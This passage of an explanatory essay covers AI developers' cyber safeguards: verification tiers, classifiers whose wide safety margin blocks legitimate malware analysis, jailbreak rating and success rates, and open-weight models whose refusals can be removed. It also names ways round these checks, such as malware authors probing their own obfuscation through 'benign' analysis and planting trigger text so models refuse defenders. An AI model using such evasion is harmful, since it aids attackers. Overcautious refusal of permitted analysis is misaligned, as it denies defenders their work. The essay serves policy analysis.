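| Prohibited | Obfuscation, packing, writing or debugging malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
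| Benign | Reverse engineering malware, analysing logs, fixing known flaws | Allow |

Fable 5 may explain how a packed program restores itself, but it shouldn't pack one. Anthropic counts obfuscation and packing as defence evasion, alongside techniques for getting past antivirus and EDR software. It accepts that defenders regularly use defence evasion too, but argues that the prohibited activities benefit attackers far more than defenders. It says the activities it considers benign have "little-to-no chance for abuse".

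Offering deobfuscation while withholding obfuscation broadly makes sense, because obfuscating code was already much easier than undoing it. But deobfuscation favours defenders slightly less than this policy assumes, because malware authors can use it to test their own obfuscation.

For the same reason, the ban may not withhold much. Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards. The rating depends partly on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and one that takes them no further gets the lowest rating whatever else it does. By that standard, a jailbreak that made Fable 5 obfuscate code no better than Tigress would barely matter, but one that produced new obfuscation that defenders' models couldn't undo would be more serious.

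### The safety margin

Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic deliberately has them block some requests that are probably harmless. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls this the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A larger margin can block many more requests from analysts than from attackers. Suppose, for illustration, that analysts send 10,000 requests about malware and attackers send 100. A classifier that blocks 90% of the attackers' requests and 2% of the analysts' blocks 90 requests from attackers and 200 from analysts. If a stricter setting raises those rates to 99% and 10%, it blocks nine more requests from attackers and 800 more from analysts.

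Anthropic tightened its classifiers soon after the launch. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software flaws, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw both models for almost three weeks. Although Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models could find the same flaws, the company trained a new classifier. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during coding and debugging.

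Malware analysis seems especially likely to fall within the margin. An analyst who wants a script deobfuscated and a criminal who wants it improved both submit malicious code and ask for a rewritten version. The deobfuscated script is still malware, and it is easier to modify than the original. Anthropic warned in *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page from October 2026, that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis on its general models. So an analyst can't count on getting an answer, even though Anthropic classes this work as benign.

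When Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July, it arranged for blocked requests to go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, so an analyst whose request is blocked may still get some help. Opus 4.8 may be able to handle a lightly disguised script, but analysts most need the stronger model for the hardest samples.

### Checking who is asking

A developer that knows who its users are can block less. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes the safeguards for security professionals whose identity and work the company has checked. The program started with one level of access and has had three since October 2026.

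| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, writing detection rules | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, imitating attackers, building offensive tools | Organisations, for up to 75 people | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 people | None |

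Malware analysts need only the lowest tier, which is open to independent researchers with a paid account and government identification. Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their data to check for misuse. Organisations must also use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant logins and stop accepting long-lived keys. Approved members may still have requests refused.

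Approval covers only a member's internal work. A security company that wants to analyse malware for its customers needs separate approval for each service or product. If its staff operate the model, they must review the results before customers receive them. The company can also build the model into a defensive product, as long as customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. These rules matter because many organisations, such as hospitals, rely on a supplier to analyse malware.

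OpenAI started its own scheme in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), by May verified defenders met fewer refusals for malware analysis and for reverse engineering compiled programs. The safeguards still blocked help with stealth, malware deployment, credential theft and persistence (keeping access to a computer after breaking in). These limits are close to Anthropic's, because obfuscation is one way to make malware stealthy.

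In August, OpenAI divided the scheme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers, Blue for most defensive work and Red for authorised attacks and advanced research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models complied with requests for advanced offensive work, such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of these requests under standard safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only under Red, complied with 95.0%. Blue therefore barely increased compliance with these requests, as OpenAI intended, but the test didn't measure how much easier Blue makes malware analysis.

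Blue also doesn't relax the safeguards on OpenAI's best models. According to OpenAI, by November Blue members met fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and several other models, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra or on GPT-6 Astra, which did very well on SRE-Bench. The standard safeguards may still allow a lot of malware analysis, but if they block a request, a Blue member has to switch models or apply for Red, which isn't open to individuals.

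OpenAI was cautious because it had concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model it placed in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and promised to extend access through Blue later. It was still working on this in November. Analysts who want to use Astra to read malware are waiting because the model can also find and exploit software flaws.

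### Three hard cases

A company that wants to protect its mobile game from piracy might ask a model to flatten a function exactly as a malware author would, and the function itself may give no clue to the purpose. Anthropic lists obfuscation under defence evasion, so it may not mean to stop a company from protecting its own app, but the list makes no exception for this. No tier of its verification scheme mentions software protection either. A refusal would probably do the company little harm, because it can use ProGuard or a commercial protector instead.

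Red teams, which attack an organisation with its permission to test its defences, have a stronger claim to obfuscation, because a test with undisguised malware would show little about how well those defences cope with disguised malware. The software-security company Cycode described prohibited uses under Anthropic's earlier, single-level scheme as "not subject to adjustment", even for members. Red Team Access now covers imitating attackers and building offensive tools. Anthropic's list of activities banned in every tier includes extortion and mass destruction of data, but not obfuscation. This omission doesn't amount to permission, so an approved team could still be refused.

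Red teams can also use Tigress, so most of their work could continue without a model. But they would find it harder to test an organisation against new AI-written obfuscation, which its defenders have had the least chance to study. Small firms may also struggle to qualify. A firm without an accreditation or another recognised credential must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and provide evidence of recent work.

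The hardest case is a malware author who tests their obfuscation by asking the model to analyse their own program. This is exactly the activity that Anthropic calls benign, and the request can be identical to a defender's, so no classifier that uses only the request can tell them apart. OpenAI's rules allow authorised defensive work on data that the user owns, which, read literally, could include the user's own malware. The rules also forbid dual-use work with malicious intent, but a criminal has no reason to disclose that intent.

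Identity checks help more here, since a criminal would have to provide a real or convincingly false identity. Retained data helps too, because a malware author would be giving the AI company a copy of the malware before releasing it. The company could look for users who repeatedly submit new versions of the same malware, as PROMPTFLUX's author did on VirusTotal. But these measures work only on people who use the company's service.

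### What attackers can use instead

Commercial safeguards don't stop everyone. In August 2026, Cisco Talos found that guardrails had given criminals little trouble, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

The strongest models may be better protected. SC Media's *Mythos level Fable model released to public* reports that automated attempts to get offensive help succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic ran the test itself. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Fable 5 was generally available for only about two months of that period and the report can't include misuse that Anthropic missed.

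Attackers can also avoid these companies by using an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the files needed to run it. Anyone can download the files and run the model on their own hardware, where no company checks their identity or retains their data. They can also modify the model to stop it refusing requests.

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated in mid-2026 that the best open-weight model was four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months previously. On AISI's shorter tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Elastic Security Labs used Opus 4.6 in its experiments, as did Hortea and colleagues. AISI didn't test obfuscation specifically, but the result casts doubt on Hortea and colleagues' conclusion that attackers still need a leading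 commercial model.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, raised the capability of open-weight models again in July. British and American government testers found that its safeguards didn't block offensive cyber work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model completed an average of 17 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

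### Removing the knowledge before release

A company that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw them or check who uses them, so any restriction has to be in the model itself. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the model's initial training text and from the practice tasks used in later training, but kept the model's general coding skills.

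*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but it removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. An attacker who cared about the difference could use DeepSeek's model instead. But Moonshot said it wanted only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and by its own assessment the released model was still behind both DeepSeek's and the best closed models.

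The test didn't measure obfuscation or deobfuscation, so it doesn't show whether filtering affects one more than the other. Filtering may well be unable to remove one skill and keep the other, because much of the knowledge a model needs to flatten a function comes from ordinary programming, which Moonshot kept. Removing examples of malware from the training data may also make a model worse at recognising malware as well as at writing it. Unlike a classifier, a filter can't take account of what a particular user wants.

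The Chinese government's draft export controls from October 2026 would restrict only the attacking side, by banning the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malware. Regulators would face the same difficulty, since a general coding model can rewrite malware with the skills it uses to rewrite any other program.

### Does the delay help defenders?

The best argument for these restrictions is that they give defenders a head start. OpenAI argues that trusted defenders should have the strongest models before attackers use AI at scale. A lead of four to seven months is long compared with most malware campaigns, which may be over in days. Defenders could use that time to analyse old samples and build deobfuscation tools, which would still work after attackers got similar models.

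But a head start helps defenders less against obfuscation than against software flaws. A defender who finds a flaw first can repair it, and then even a stronger model won't help an attacker exploit it. Defenders can also prepare for known obfuscation techniques and perhaps for similar ones, but an attacker who gets a better model six months later can still use it to invent something new. The head start is also shrinking, and AISI warns in The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* that this leaves defenders less time to prepare.

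Critics could reply that the restrictions burden defenders more than attackers. Legitimate analysts have to prove who they are, meet security requirements and stay within the approved uses, and some may not qualify. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, which could include companies that investigate state-sponsored malware. Criminals can ignore the rules, and free obfuscation tools already give them much of what the developers withhold. Malware authors can also add text to their code that triggers the safeguards, so that the model refuses to analyse it for defenders.

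This burden depends on what happens after a refusal. In the earlier hypothetical example, handing one sample in ten to a human expert raised the average cost of an analysis from $5 to $85. If a second model can analyse the refused samples for another $5 each, the average is $5.50. Analysts who depend on one provider could therefore lose most of what AI saves them, while those with a good alternative lose very little.

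Open-weight models can be that alternative. An analyst can run one without applying for access or sending a confidential sample to another company, and can modify it if it refuses. Defenders who are refused by the best closed models can therefore still use models that are roughly four to seven months behind them, as attackers do. Organisations without the hardware or staff to run a large model still depend on a supplier, and on whether the AI companies approve that supplier's product.
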